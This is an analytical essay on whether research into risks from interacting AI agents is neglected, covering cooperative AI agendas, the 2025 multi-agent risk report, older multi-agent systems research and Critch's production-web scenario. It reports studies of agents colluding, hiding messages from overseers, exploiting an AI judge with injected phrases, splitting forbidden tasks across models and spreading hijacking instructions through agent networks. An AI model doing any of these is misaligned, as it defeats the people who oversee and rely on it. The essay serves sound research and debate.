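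The hypothesis depends heavily on the condition "widely shared". If landlords have agents that bargain and threaten expertly and tenants have none, nothing cancels out the landlords' advantage. Dafoe and colleagues concede that their argument is weaker for abilities that destroy things, but suggest that deterrence often balances those too, because the world has not seen more destruction since nuclear weapons arrived. That evidence comes from a single run of history, and elsewhere in the agenda they describe the Cuban Missile Crisis as a near catastrophe.

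"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" treats the balance of benefits and harms as an open question and suggests looking for skills that favour cooperation. For example, an agent can ignore cheap talk if listening does it no good, and a contract binds only those who agree to it. But if the hypothesis that such skills do more good than harm is wrong, more research of the kind the paper recommends could make some multi-agent risks worse, because agents that coordinate better may also collude better. The claim that there is too little research on cooperation is therefore separate from the claim that there is too little research on the dangers of interacting agents, and someone could accept either one without the other.

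### A workshop and a foundation

The agenda accompanied a workshop on cooperative AI at the 2020 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. On 4 May 2021, Dafoe and others announced the Cooperative AI Foundation in a commentary in the journal *Nature*. The foundation started with a promise of $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit that later changed its name to Polaris Ventures. It listed among its prospective trustees Dafoe and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic and a co-author of the debate proposal. According to the EA Forum's entry on Polaris Ventures, the funder also gave Carnegie Mellon University $3 million in September 2021 to help set up a cooperative AI laboratory under Vincent Conitzer, who has since argued for using voting theory in alignment.

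Within a year of the agenda, cooperative AI had a dedicated funder and the money for a university laboratory. Any neglect in 2020 may not have lasted, so a claim that it did needs evidence from later research.

Some sympathetic readers doubted the agenda's methods more than its aims. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind but was giving his own opinion, agreed in the Alignment Newsletter that better cooperation would probably improve the world. He was most hopeful about AI tools that help people cooperate. For cooperation between AI systems, Dafoe and his co-authors had promoted training several agents together by trial and error. Shah thought it might work better to train a large language model on text first and then teach it to cooperate using human judgments. A count of cooperation research that included only agents trained together would miss work on cooperative language models.

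### Clifton's agenda on conflict

Clifton (2020) published a narrower and darker agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, eleven months before Dafoe and colleagues published theirs. Clifton wants to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation, including destructive conflict and extortion, between transformative AI systems or between people who use them. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

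Clifton's motive also differs from that of Dafoe and colleagues. He worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to reduce s-risks, or risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. In the preface to his agenda, the group calls s-risks from conflict among the most "important, tractable, and neglected" s-risks. It gives no count to support the claim of neglect, which rests on its own judgment. The group later cited the agenda by Dafoe and colleagues as an example of work with other motives.

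Clifton draws more on theories of war than Dafoe and colleagues, who draw mostly on machine learning. Political scientists have asked why rational states ever fight, since fighting wastes resources they could have divided. One possible answer is that some prizes are indivisible. Clifton repeats a counterexample in which two countries claim a territory worth d to each of them. The first would win a war with probability p, and each would lose c by fighting. Their expected payoffs from war are pd − c and (1 − p)d − c. If both trust a simulator that estimates p correctly, they can instead let it pick the winner at random with the same odds, which raises their expected payoffs to pd and (1 − p)d. With d = 100, p = 0.6 and c = 20, the first country gets 60 rather than 40 on average, and the second gets 40 rather than 20.

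Clifton concludes that two other causes of war are more plausible, namely that the parties can't make binding promises and that they hide what they know, for instance about their own strength. The simulator illustrates both difficulties, because the loser of the draw has to hand over the territory and the two sides must first agree on p.

AI could change these conditions. Agents might be able to inspect each other's workings or rewrite themselves so that they can't break a promise, which would make both peaceful settlements and threats more credible. Clifton worries about commitment races, in which each party hurries to bind itself before the other does, like two Chicken players who both throw away their steering wheels. Greater transparency might discourage this or encourage it, since a driver gains little by throwing away the wheel if the other driver can't see.

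Clifton also wants researchers to develop surrogate goals, a little-discussed idea he credits to earlier work by Baumann. An agent would commit to responding to threats against a decoy as if it cared about the decoy. For example, a factory's agent might treat a threat to a worthless token as seriously as a threat to the factory. A blackmailer would then have reason to threaten the token, and carrying out the threat would do little harm.

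Shah accepted that the agenda addressed neglected problems, but questioned whether they deserved priority. In a comment on the Center on Long-Term Risk's preface, he wrote that the agenda's focus made sense for people who think s-risks matter far more than human extinction. For everyone else, he expected other technical safety work to achieve more, because it could directly address what he thought was a likelier danger, an AI system that doesn't care about people. He acknowledged that Clifton's questions might matter a lot for research on AI strategy.

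Clifton and three of Dafoe's co-authors, Hughes, Leibo and Larson, later contributed to the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues.

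## The 2025 claim that AI safety research neglects interaction between agents

Hammond and colleagues applied a complaint about AI research in general to AI safety research. Dafoe and colleagues had mostly asked what agents need to cooperate, while the 2025 report lists ways groups of agents can cause harm, including by cooperating too well. It grew out of conversations in 2023 between researchers at the Cooperative AI Foundation and members of a British government team that has since become the AI Security Institute. It has 44 authors from universities, nonprofits and AI companies such as Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

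### Three ways for a group to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents want and by whether people want them to cooperate.

| | People want the agents to cooperate | People want the agents to compete or act independently |
|---|---|---|
| The agents have the same goal | Miscoordination: two robots from one warehouse block each other in a doorway | Collusion: an AI inspector passes faulty work because it shares the worker's aim |
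| The agents' goals partly overlap | Conflict: two firms' agents abandon a deal that would have helped both | Collusion: rival shops' pricing programs keep prices high |

They leave out zero-sum settings in which people would like the agents to cooperate.

People rarely have identical goals. Even teammates who both want to win a match may each want to score the winning goal. But a developer can give two AI agents identical goals, so Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination mainly where one principal puts several agents on the same job. They think miscoordination will tend to fade as agents communicate better, whereas greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse.

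As evidence of conflict, they cite an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), who let language models run eight simulated countries. All five models tested escalated in some way, even from neutral starting conditions and with peaceful options available. No real country was at stake in the simulation, so this is weak evidence about how such models would behave as military advisers, but it is a reason to test them before anyone relies on their advice.

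Some of the evidence on collusion comes from real markets. Many German petrol stations began to use adaptive pricing programs in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2020) found that adopting them raised profit margins by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with more than one seller. This could happen without any intent to collude, because each program could learn from experience that its rival quickly matches a price cut, which makes the cut pointless. Hammond and colleagues warn that existing law may not cover this kind of collusion.

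Agents might also collude by hiding messages in ordinary text. Motwani and colleagues (2024) asked one model to write innocent-looking text containing a message that a second model could decode without an equally capable overseer noticing. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the much older GPT-2 showed no such ability. The researchers told the models to hide the messages, so the result doesn't show whether they would do it without being told to.

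### Seven risk factors

The three failure modes describe how a group fails. Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors, which are mechanisms that can bring about any of those failures:

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something that another doesn't and may gain by hiding it. A buyer's agent that expects the seller's agent to conceal a used car's faults may refuse to buy even a good car.
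- Network effects: a small change at one point can spread through the connections between agents and alter the whole group. Gu and colleagues (2024) showed that one doctored image could pass hijacking instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents.
- Selection pressures: training favours whichever agents perform best, as do the choices of developers and customers, and the traits that win may be harmful. Fu and colleagues (2023) found that repeated play and self-criticism made language models more aggressive bargainers.
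- Destabilising dynamics: agents that react to one another can amplify a disturbance until nobody can predict or control the result. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while high-frequency trading programs bought and sold at great speed.
- Commitment and trust: agents that can't make believable promises miss good deals, but agents that can may also make threats or be unable to back down. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated.
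- Emergent agency: a group can have abilities or goals that none of its members has. One termite can't build a mound, but a colony can.
- Multi-agent security: attackers can target the links between agents or split a forbidden task among several of them. Jones and colleagues (2024) got vulnerable computer code from single models less than 3% of the time, but from a strong, cautious model combined with a weaker, less restricted one 43% of the time.

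Gu and colleagues found that the number of steps needed to infect the whole network grows only with the logarithm of its size, which makes the million-agent result less surprising. If the number of infected agents doubles every round, one infected agent becomes 1,024 after ten rounds and more than a million after twenty. Infecting a network a thousand times larger would take only about ten more rounds. Whether a real attack would spread this way depends on how often agents accept what other agents send them.

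Hammond and colleagues say the seven factors overlap and may not be a complete list. For example, hidden information might start a conflict, a feedback loop might make it worse, and a lack of trust might prevent the agents from settling it.

Thirteen case studies illustrate the catalogue. The clearest real harms came from fairly simple software, such as the petrol stations' pricing programs. Later research concluded that trading programs contributed to the 2010 crash by exploiting temporary market imbalances, but didn't cause it. The case studies show that interacting programs can cause unintended harm. They are weaker support for the claim that advanced agents pose distinct risks, because the cases with language models come from experiments and simulations.

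Some cases hardly involve interacting agents. Alongside Dead Hand, Hammond and colleagues describe an American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people aboard. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted it. A single automated system can cause that kind of accident, so the case seems to fall outside their own scope rule.

The report has no case study of emergent agency because the researchers knew of no example in which a group of advanced AI agents had become a collective agent, or in which a collective agent posed an obvious risk. They think that separate tools for planning research, predicting molecular properties and synthesising chemicals could together design dangerous compounds, but acknowledge that this part of the report is speculative.

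### The driving experiment

Hammond and colleagues ran three new experiments for the report. The first was the driving experiment mentioned earlier, in which the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations and the untuned pair in 2 of 40. It worked as follows:

1. GPT-4, a stronger model, wrote questions and answers about American and Indian driving rules, and people checked them.
2. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on each set, which means that they trained it further on those examples.
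3. They set up scenes on a two-lane road with an emergency vehicle approaching from behind.
4. A version of GPT-4 that can interpret images described each scene in words to both copies.
5. Each copy chose an action, such as moving to the right lane or keeping its speed.
6. The researchers counted a failure whenever the two choices conflicted and blocked the emergency vehicle.

This tests zero-shot coordination, in which agents have to act together without having practised together. Neither driver could learn the other's habits from earlier encounters.

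The gap between 31 and 2 is far too large to be due to chance, but the comparison doesn't fully isolate its cause. Unlike the specialised drivers, the untuned ones had no extra training and also matched each other. Hammond and colleagues report no test with two copies trained on the same country's rules. If such a pair had cleared the road almost every time, the mismatch would clearly be to blame, but if it had often failed, part of the problem would be that the extra training made GPT-3.5 a worse driver.

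The setting is also artificial. Hammond and colleagues say the experiment may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous control. Besides, cars on the same road normally follow the same country's law, and a manufacturer could tell its software which country it is in.

GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and is far weaker than current models, so the experiment doesn't show how often today's agents would fail. A newer model might notice the road signs or the other car's number plate and work out which rule applies.

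The result can still illustrate the danger of mismatched conventions. Greater intelligence doesn't always remove this danger, because conventions are arbitrary and there may be no clue to which one is in use. Suppose one company's booking agent writes "03/04" for 3 April and another company's agent reads it as 4 March. Both formats are sensible, and the second agent can't tell from the digits alone which date the first one meant, however well it reasons. It could ask, if it realised the date was ambiguous.

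### Two more experiments with older models

The second experiment tested whether errors build up as text passes through a chain of AI editors. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote each article in different styles, such as one for teenagers, and answered the questions after every rewrite. Its answers were about 96% correct at first and less than 60% correct by the eighth rewrite.

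Hammond and colleagues present this as a network effect, but one model did all the rewriting, and a single user who asked for eight rewrites in a row would presumably get a similar result. The score also doesn't separate facts the rewrites changed from facts they left out, and a humorous version of a news story may drop a date without misleading anyone.

The third experiment tested whether an AI system would cheat an AI judge. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 2, an older Meta model, on 120 invented documents, including emails and newspaper articles. The documents mentioned that certain phrases can make a language model ignore its instructions. The researchers then told the model to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score from 0 to 10.

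When the researchers told the model that another language model would score the reviews, it tried the trick in about 4% of cases and got a score of 1,000. When they told it that a human would score them, it never tried. Asked for the lowest possible score instead, it adapted the trick and got −1,000. The experiment shows that a model can learn about a weakness from documents and exploit it without being told to, but not that models invent such attacks, since the documents had taught it the trick. When the researchers trained the model further with the judge's scores as its reward, attempts quickly became more common.

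The result is also relevant to multi-agent alignment techniques such as debate. Drexler (2022) thinks developers can fairly easily prevent the AI systems in such setups from colluding, for example by restricting their communication or giving them different training data and objectives. Hammond and colleagues reply that very few researchers have tested how well these alignment techniques withstand collusion.

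### What supports the claim of neglect

Hammond and colleagues write in their executive summary, introduction and conclusion that the risks of advanced multi-agent systems have been "systematically underappreciated and understudied". They give two reasons for the lack of attention. Groups of advanced agents were still rare or worked in tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses, and researchers were far from being able to make even one advanced system behave safely and ethically, which is a simpler problem.

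Both reasons explain why people might have neglected the subject, but they don't show that people did. They could also justify giving it little attention while few agents interact. The complaint therefore depends on a forecast that large numbers of agents will soon interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged in *New Report*, its February 2025 post announcing the publication, that most of the dynamics it described "have not yet emerged", but it expected interacting agents to become normal soon.

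The evidence for neglect itself is thinner. Hammond and colleagues state that the vast majority of safety research concerns a single AI system, often with a single human, and cite seven works from 2012 to 2024 as examples. They add that other surveys of AI risk focus mainly on individual systems. For example, Amodei and colleagues (2016) listed five problems, including harmful side effects and systems that exploit flaws in their reward. Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) sorted safety problems in machine learning into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety.

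Surveys are reasonable evidence of what researchers considered central, since people who write them try to cover a field, but they don't reliably show how much work exists on less central subjects. A survey from 2016 also can't show how people responded to language-model agents that arrived years later.

Hammond and colleagues don't count papers, researchers or money anywhere in the report. Their section on governance suggests that public and private bodies should fund research on multi-agent risks, and cites three existing funders as examples, including the foundation itself, but gives no amounts. The acknowledgements list six sources of support for one author alone, Christian Schroeder de Witt of Oxford, including the British government and OpenAI. Some of that money may have paid for other work, so the list doesn't settle whether the research is neglected, but it does show that researchers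 in the area could find funders.

Hammond and colleagues also mention Mogul's 2006 work on failures that emerge from interacting computer systems and Manheim's 2019 list of multi-agent failure modes. They distinguish their approach from both, since Mogul wasn't writing about advanced AI agents and Manheim explained failures through over-optimisation, in which a system pursues an imperfect measure of success at the expense of the real aim. These differences are a good reason for another report, but the earlier work makes "understudied" a matter of degree.

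Their narrower claims are easier to check, because a reader can refute them by finding the work they say is missing. They name four works on collusion between language-model agents and call the subject "highly under-explored". They write that methods by which agents reward each other for cooperating had worked in fairly simple simulated worlds, but that nobody had yet really transferred them to language-model agents. They also cite two surveys of multi-agent tests for language models and say that these tests don't typically examine how different training affects the risk factors.

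The gaps are also uneven, even within Hammond and colleagues' list of ethical concerns. They say that researchers have studied well how small leaks of private information about the same people add up across several systems, but that little is understood about how small unfairnesses add up across systems.

### Two allied claims

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025, revised April 2026) makes a similar criticism about security, the protection of systems from attackers. It says that threats arising from interaction between agents are understudied and that existing research is scattered across seven fields, from game theory to cybersecurity. It proposes multi-agent security as a new field to bring this research together.

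Calling research "scattered" partly contradicts calling it "understudied", since there has to be a fair amount of research before it can be scattered. But scattered research can still leave gaps. Suppose a shop's agent hides instructions in a product description, and a shopper's agent obeys them and then recommends the product to other agents. A computer security expert might study the hidden instructions, a game theorist the shop's incentive, and a specialist in complex systems the spread. Each could do good work on one part while nobody worked out how to stop the whole chain. In that case, getting the three specialists to collaborate might solve the problem, and could cost far less than starting a large research programme.

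According to the paper, agents that can exchange free-form messages can take on new kinds of tasks, but they can also collude in secret or coordinate attacks. To guard against this, a company could make its agents fill in fixed forms instead, but they would then be less useful.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind claim in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that safety research has mostly aimed to safeguard individual systems. They worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a general-purpose system that can do any task people routinely do. Researchers usually imagine AGI as a single system that one developer builds and tests. Tomašev and colleagues think it might instead appear first as a "patchwork" of less capable agents that pass work to one another.

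They give the example of a financial report. One agent splits up the job, a second finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses the trends. The first agent then writes the summary. Together, the agents can produce a report that none of them could produce alone. If agents learned to form such teams for nearly every kind of work, the network could amount to an AGI even though no developer intended to build one. Companies might not notice, because a test of any single agent would show nothing unusual.

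Tomašev and colleagues support the claim that the field has concentrated on single systems by listing methods that developers designed with one powerful system in mind, such as RLHF and monitoring a model's written reasoning. Like Hammond and colleagues, they give examples of this focus but do not measure it. They also credit Drexler with an earlier account of how superintelligent abilities could come from many limited AI services.

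How much attention the patchwork scenario deserves depends partly on whether single systems remain limited. Tomašev and colleagues noted in December 2025 that most models could not handle software tasks that would take a person three hours or more. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, which developed that measure, put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The better single models become, the less likely a patchwork is to reach general ability first. The economic part of the argument still holds, since a company may prefer several cheap specialists to one expensive generalist.

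Tomašev and colleagues also think that a group of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can watch and restrict messages and payments between agents more easily than the reasoning inside one system. For example, they propose charging agents a fee for filling a shared database with redundant material, because that material would make every other agent's searches slower and less accurate. If they are right, research on groups of agents could help make powerful AI safer, as well as prevent the harms that groups cause.

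### Researchers who call their own subject neglected

Most of the people who make these claims work on the subject they call neglected. Lewis Hammond is research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation. Schroeder de Witt led the security section of the 2025 report and is an author of *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. Tomašev was the lead author of *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a paper about markets in which AI agents trade with one another. He and his colleagues later called for more work on the safety of such markets.

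These researchers would benefit if funders believed the subject was neglected, which is a reason to want evidence beyond their word. But they may have started working on it because they already thought it was neglected. Researchers who study single systems also have a stake, because money for multi-agent work could come out of their budgets.

Specialists are also most likely to know what is missing from their own field. Hammond and colleagues' familiarity with the area makes them more credible when they say that few people have tested whether safety methods withstand collusion. It adds less credibility to their claim that safety researchers as a whole give interaction between agents too little attention, because judging that claim requires comparing this work with everything else those researchers do.

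The three documents share authors, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than if three separate groups had each surveyed safety research and reached the same conclusion. Four of the 2025 report's authors, including Schroeder de Witt, also worked on the security paper, and two others, Matija Franklin and Sébastien Krier, are among the DeepMind paper's five authors. The 44 names on the 2025 report also shouldn't be counted as 44 endorsements, because thirteen of those people acted as advisers and a note on the first page says that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

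## The view that other fields already study these problems

Computer scientists have studied interacting programs for decades, and many may find the word "understudied" strange. They have their own conference and journal, and they teach theorems about auctions that economists proved in the 1960s and 1970s. On this view, people worried about groups of language-model agents should mostly learn and apply the existing results, because a new research programme would spend years rediscovering them.

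Both agendas concede much of this. Dafoe and colleagues describe the relevant earlier work as vast. They note that Kraus argued in 1997 for studying mixed-motive as well as purely cooperative problems, and that their own agenda also uses her dimensions for sorting the field, such as the number of agents and the degree of common interest. Hammond and colleagues call decentralised coordination well studied, and they recommend learning from how regulators handle financial markets.

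### A field with its own conference

Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, uses the field's history to argue that "agentic AI" is largely a new label for old ideas. Around 1990, the US defence research agency ARPA started a project to let programs from different makers share knowledge. Its researchers concluded that such programs need a common format, agreed meanings for their terms, and a way to mark whether a message is, say, a question or an offer. In 1995, Wooldridge and Jennings defined an agent as a system that acts flexibly and autonomously to meet its design goals, and listed the ability to deal with other agents among its main properties. The standards body FIPA began publishing protocols for agents in 1996.

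These standards addressed problems that people now describe as new. The two booking agents that read "03/04" as different dates would have agreed on the date if they had shared a vocabulary that fixed its format. European researchers later ran a large programme on negotiation, trust and reputation among software agents. Botti writes that by 2010 the problems of coordinating several AI systems were "already actively studied and partially solved".

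The field's main conference, AAMAS, began in 2002 as a merger of three older meetings. IFAAMAS, the foundation that runs the conference, reports in its *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2026) that the 2026 meeting in Cyprus received 1,842 abstracts. Reviewers assessed the 1,359 papers left after withdrawals and removals for rule violations, and accepted 338 (about a quarter) as full papers and 193 as extended abstracts. AAMAS (2026) reported after the event that more than 950 people from 45 countries took part and that submissions were about 50% higher than in any previous year.

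One conference therefore publishes several hundred pieces a year on interacting agents, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that hardly anyone studies them. It is less clear how many of these pieces concern harm. None of the conference's eleven subject areas is devoted to safety. The closest by name covers coordination, institutions, norms and ethics, and it received roughly 53 submissions, compared with 385 on learning and 285 on game theory and economics. Other areas may include relevant work, since a paper on auctions that resist cheating would probably be submitted under game theory and economics.

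### When cooperation can last

The theory of repeated games is one of the most useful things the older fields have to offer. The earlier calculation about skippers who fish every season can be extended to any Prisoner's Dilemma. Let T be the payoff for cheating a partner who cooperates, R the payoff when both cooperate and P the payoff when both cheat. If one act of cheating ends cooperation for good, the cheat gains T − R once and loses R − P in every later round. With future payoffs discounted by δ per round, cheating doesn't pay if

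T − R ≤ (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ).

With the fishery's payoffs (T = 1.5, R = 1 and P = 0), this gives the same threshold as before, δ ≥ ⅓. The derivation doesn't assume that the players are human. Two firms' AI purchasing agents that deal with each other every week and keep records meet its conditions about as well as two human buyers do.

Suppose instead that a skipper who overfishes is identified only with probability q, and that everyone carries on as before if he isn't. The expected loss shrinks to q times its former size, and the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2q). If q is 0.1, the threshold rises to about 0.83, and if q is 0, no amount of patience is enough. AI agents could easily lower q, because an operator can retire an agent that has cheated and start a copy under a new name. The theorem would still hold, but its conditions may no longer be met. Engineers can also use the theorem to decide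 what to build, and Hammond and colleagues propose unique identifiers for agents partly so that each agent's reputation stays with it.

Misunderstandings can cut cooperation short even when both sides are patient. Suppose both skippers rely on a sensor that wrongly reports overfishing in 5% of seasons, and that any report ends cooperation forever. The patience they need rises only from 0.33 to about 0.35, but their cooperation now lasts just 20 seasons on average. Punishing for a single season instead requires more patience, about 0.54, but a false alarm then leads to one bad season rather than a permanent end to cooperation. Language-model agents that exchange free text will sometimes misread each other, so forgiving rules may suit them better than permanent punishment.

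The theory shows that cooperation can last but does not guarantee it. Overfishing every season is also an equilibrium, however patient the skippers are. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which language models played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude models cooperated 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 groups began at about 70% and declined, and Gemini groups often fell below 60%. These models are old, but equilibrium theory alone would not have predicted which of them would cooperate. Repetition can also help agents cooperate against the public, as when pricing programs learn to keep prices high.

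### Rules that make honest reports pay

Mechanism design reverses game theory by starting with a desired outcome and looking for rules under which self-interested parties will produce it. The difficulty is usually that the parties know things the organiser doesn't, such as how much they would pay, and may gain by lying about them.

A sealed-bid second-price auction solves this for a single item. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a delivery company's agent values a landing slot at €50, and let p be the highest rival bid.

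- If the agent bids €50, it wins whenever p is below €50 and pays p.
- If it bids €60, the result changes only when p is between €50 and €60, and then it wins the slot for more than the slot is worth.
- If it bids €40, the result changes only when p is between €40 and €50, and then it misses a slot it could have had at a profit.

An honest bid is therefore at least as good as any other, whatever the rivals do. The agent doesn't need to predict its rivals, train with them or trust them, so the result is unusually robust for agents that meet strangers. The auction is one of a family called Groves mechanisms, which work when the parties can make payments and each cares about its payoff in money.

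These mechanisms involve trade-offs. A seller might accept anything above €60 for a part, and a buyer might pay up to €80. Each reports a figure to a broker, and the sale goes ahead if the buyer's figure is higher. If the broker charges the buyer the seller's figure, €60, and pays the seller the buyer's figure, €80, neither can get a better price by lying, and every worthwhile sale takes place. But the broker loses €20 on this one. Theorists have proved several limits on what such rules can achieve, so adopting them for AI agents would mean choosing which good property to give up.

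Collusion is a more serious weakness. If the buyer agrees to report €1,000 and the seller €0, the broker pays out €1,000 and collects nothing, and the buyer and seller can share the money. In the auction, a seller could easily copy its own agent and enter the copy as a fake bidder to push up the price. A buyer gains nothing from entering copies of itself, since an extra bid can only raise what it pays.

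Hammond and colleagues also cite Paes Leme and colleagues (2024), who found that automated bidders that learn by trial and error in second-price auctions can fail to settle on bidding their true values. Honesty is a best reply in these auctions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner will find it. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, add that guarantees proved for one model of a situation may fail when an agent misreads language, lacks information or uses a tool with unexpected effects. For example, an agent that misunderstands its principal's budget will report the wrong number even if it reports honestly.

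### The Flash Crash and the trading halts

Financial regulators have dealt with interacting algorithms in practice. During the 15-minute plunge of 6 May 2010, trading volume was almost eight times that of the same period the day before. Hammond and colleagues warn that such falls could become much worse if a handful of AI models made decisions for a vast number of seemingly different traders, who might then all sell at once.

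During the crash, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds, and the future's price began to recover soon afterwards. In June 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved a wider rule, under which exchanges would pause trading in any S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes.

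This is good evidence that existing institutions can cope. Regulators found a symptom they could measure and a way to interrupt the feedback loop, without anyone having to align the trading programs or read their code. They didn't need a research field called multi-agent safety, although the wider rule came only after the crash.

The remedy works because stock markets have features that many groups of agents will lack. Trades pass through a few exchanges, which can all stop at once. Everybody can see the price, and a five-minute pause does little harm. If thousands of personal assistants book, cancel and resell hospital appointments by email, no single operator can stop them all, there is no obvious number to watch, and a pause could leave patients without care. Hammond and colleagues suggest adapting the idea for safety-critical systems, such as by making agents return to earlier strategies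 when their behaviour crosses a threshold, though somebody would still have to find the right threshold for each system.

### Learners, strangers and readable code

The strongest reply to this view is that many of the older fields' proofs concern agents unlike the ones people are now deploying. Hammond and colleagues say that results on whether learning agents reach stable behavior often assume that all the agents learn in the same or nearly the same way. They also say that researchers have mostly studied unstable dynamics in small, abstract games with simple learners.

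Q-learning is a standard method in which an agent updates its estimate of how good each action is. A single agent using it in a stable environment reaches the best policy under modest conditions. When several learners have partly conflicting interests, each one's changes alter the problem the others are trying to solve, and they can cycle forever. Other theorists have found that chaotic behaviour, which is extremely sensitive to small differences at the start, can become the norm as the number of learners grows, though Hammond and colleagues knew of no case among frontier AI systems. Both the single-agent guarantee and the proof that it doesn't carry over to several learners came from the older literature.

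Some of the supposedly new conditions are not very new. Researchers on "ad hoc teamwork" have asked since at least 2010 how an agent can work with partners it has never met, so the field does not always assume joint training. The older result that agents with the same goal can coordinate by announcing their plans also holds when they use ordinary language. Better language skills make this kind of coordination easier, but the agents still have to notice that there is something to agree on.

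Hammond and colleagues cite work from as early as 1984 on agents that can read one another's code. Suppose each skipper lets a program that can read the other's program make the season's decision, and both submit this one: "Hold back if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise overfish." Both hold back and get 1. If a skipper submits any other program, his opponent's program overfishes, so he gets at most 0. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even if they fish only once, though it cannot be one in the ordinary game.

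The trick works poorly with language models. A model's "code" is mostly an enormous set of numbers, and reading them doesn't reveal what the model will do. Two copies of a model may also behave differently because their principals gave them different instructions. An agent might instead run a copy of its counterpart on test cases before dealing with it. The older theory is promising, but Hammond and colleagues write that mutual code-reading has yet to find practical applications, and that nobody has studied the testing approach with agents in real strategic situations.

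### Do language-model researchers use the older work?

Researchers in the older field complain that many people now building groups of agents ignore it. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark* (2025), a position paper by La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues including Wooldridge, says that much research on groups of language models borrows the field's vocabulary without its principles. In their slides, La Malfa and colleagues object that cooperation between such agents often follows a script, and that the agents typically take turns instead of acting at the same time. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) and Botti both warn against "reinventing the wheel".

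These critics have a stake in the matter because they want more people to cite and build on their work. But their complaint about scripts also bears on the 2025 claim of neglect. If one developer wires five copies of a model into a fixed sequence, the result is more like a single program with five steps than a market of rival agents. Researchers may therefore learn little about conflict or collusion from much of the current work on "multi-agent" language models, and the volume of that work would be poor evidence that they are already studying those risks.

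The older field is also turning to language models. In 2026, AAMAS added a subject area for generative and agentic AI, and reviewers accepted 18% of its roughly 191 submissions as full papers. In a report by the AAMAS community, Mirsky and colleagues propose combining the two traditions. For example, a language model could suggest what a partner believes or has promised, while a separate, explicit record tracks the evidence and exposes contradictions. They acknowledge that older systems needed a lot of hand-engineering to acquire such knowledge, which language models could now help supply.

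*Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) identifies a harder obstacle to applying some of the older methods to language models. In its example, an agent has to make an appointment with a particular person, finds that the person is busy, and books somebody else who is free. Older agent designs represent goals and commitments explicitly, so a designer can check whether the agent was committed to seeing that person or only to having a meeting. A language model may behave sensibly for a long time without there being anything comparable to inspect.

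## The view that multi-agent safety work can wait

Some researchers agree that groups of AI agents could do serious harm, and that auction rules and trading halts won't prevent all of it, but still think safety researchers should work on something else for now. They have several reasons, and rebutting one may not rebut the others.

### One safe agent before two

Making interacting agents safe includes making each agent safe. If a company can't get its own agent to follow instructions, it can't promise another company that the agent will keep a bargain. Hammond and colleagues mention this difficulty themselves when explaining why so few safety researchers had studied groups of agents.

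Martín Soto, who argued in 2024 for large experiments on groups of AI agents, accepts much of this. He thinks that many multi-agent measures will need some success with single-agent alignment, and he lists three conditions for work like his to make a difference:

- No single AI system quickly gains control of nearly everything.
- Researchers align individual agents well enough.
- Capable, aligned agents don't solve their coordination problems without help.

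He puts the chance that such agents won't automatically avoid catastrophic conflict at 65%. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that no system takes over and a 50% chance that alignment then goes well enough. The probability that all three conditions hold is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.65, or about 16%. Someone who gives alignment only a 10% chance gets about 3%, and will understandably prefer to work on alignment.

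Those conditions apply to catastrophes involving very capable agents, but not to ordinary harms. Regulators made stock markets safer after the 2010 crash without aligning the trading programs. Soto also points out that an AI product may consist of several model instances that pass work to one another, so findings about groups of agents could help developers who think they are building one agent.

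Some people expect one system to improve itself so quickly that everything important happens inside it, which would make studying groups of agents nearly irrelevant. Soto doesn't rule this out, but he thinks nobody should be close to certain of it. He adds that earlier rivalry between agents could still affect what the winning system is like.

### The production web

A more ambitious argument for waiting is that aligned and capable AI assistants will help the people they serve to coordinate. Researchers argued about this at length under a 2021 post by Critch, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The post tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no one person or machine is the cause. In the main one, the "production web", events unfold as follows:

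1. Software companies build AI assistants that can recommend business decisions and manage staff.
2. Companies that use them outpace companies that don't, so nearly everybody adopts them, and software replaces even some chief executives.
3. The most automated companies trade more and more with each other, until together they can run without anything from outside.
4. They sell people cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they harm consumers, and regulators can no longer follow how they work.
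5. People realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, but by then they depend on them too much to stop them.
6. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

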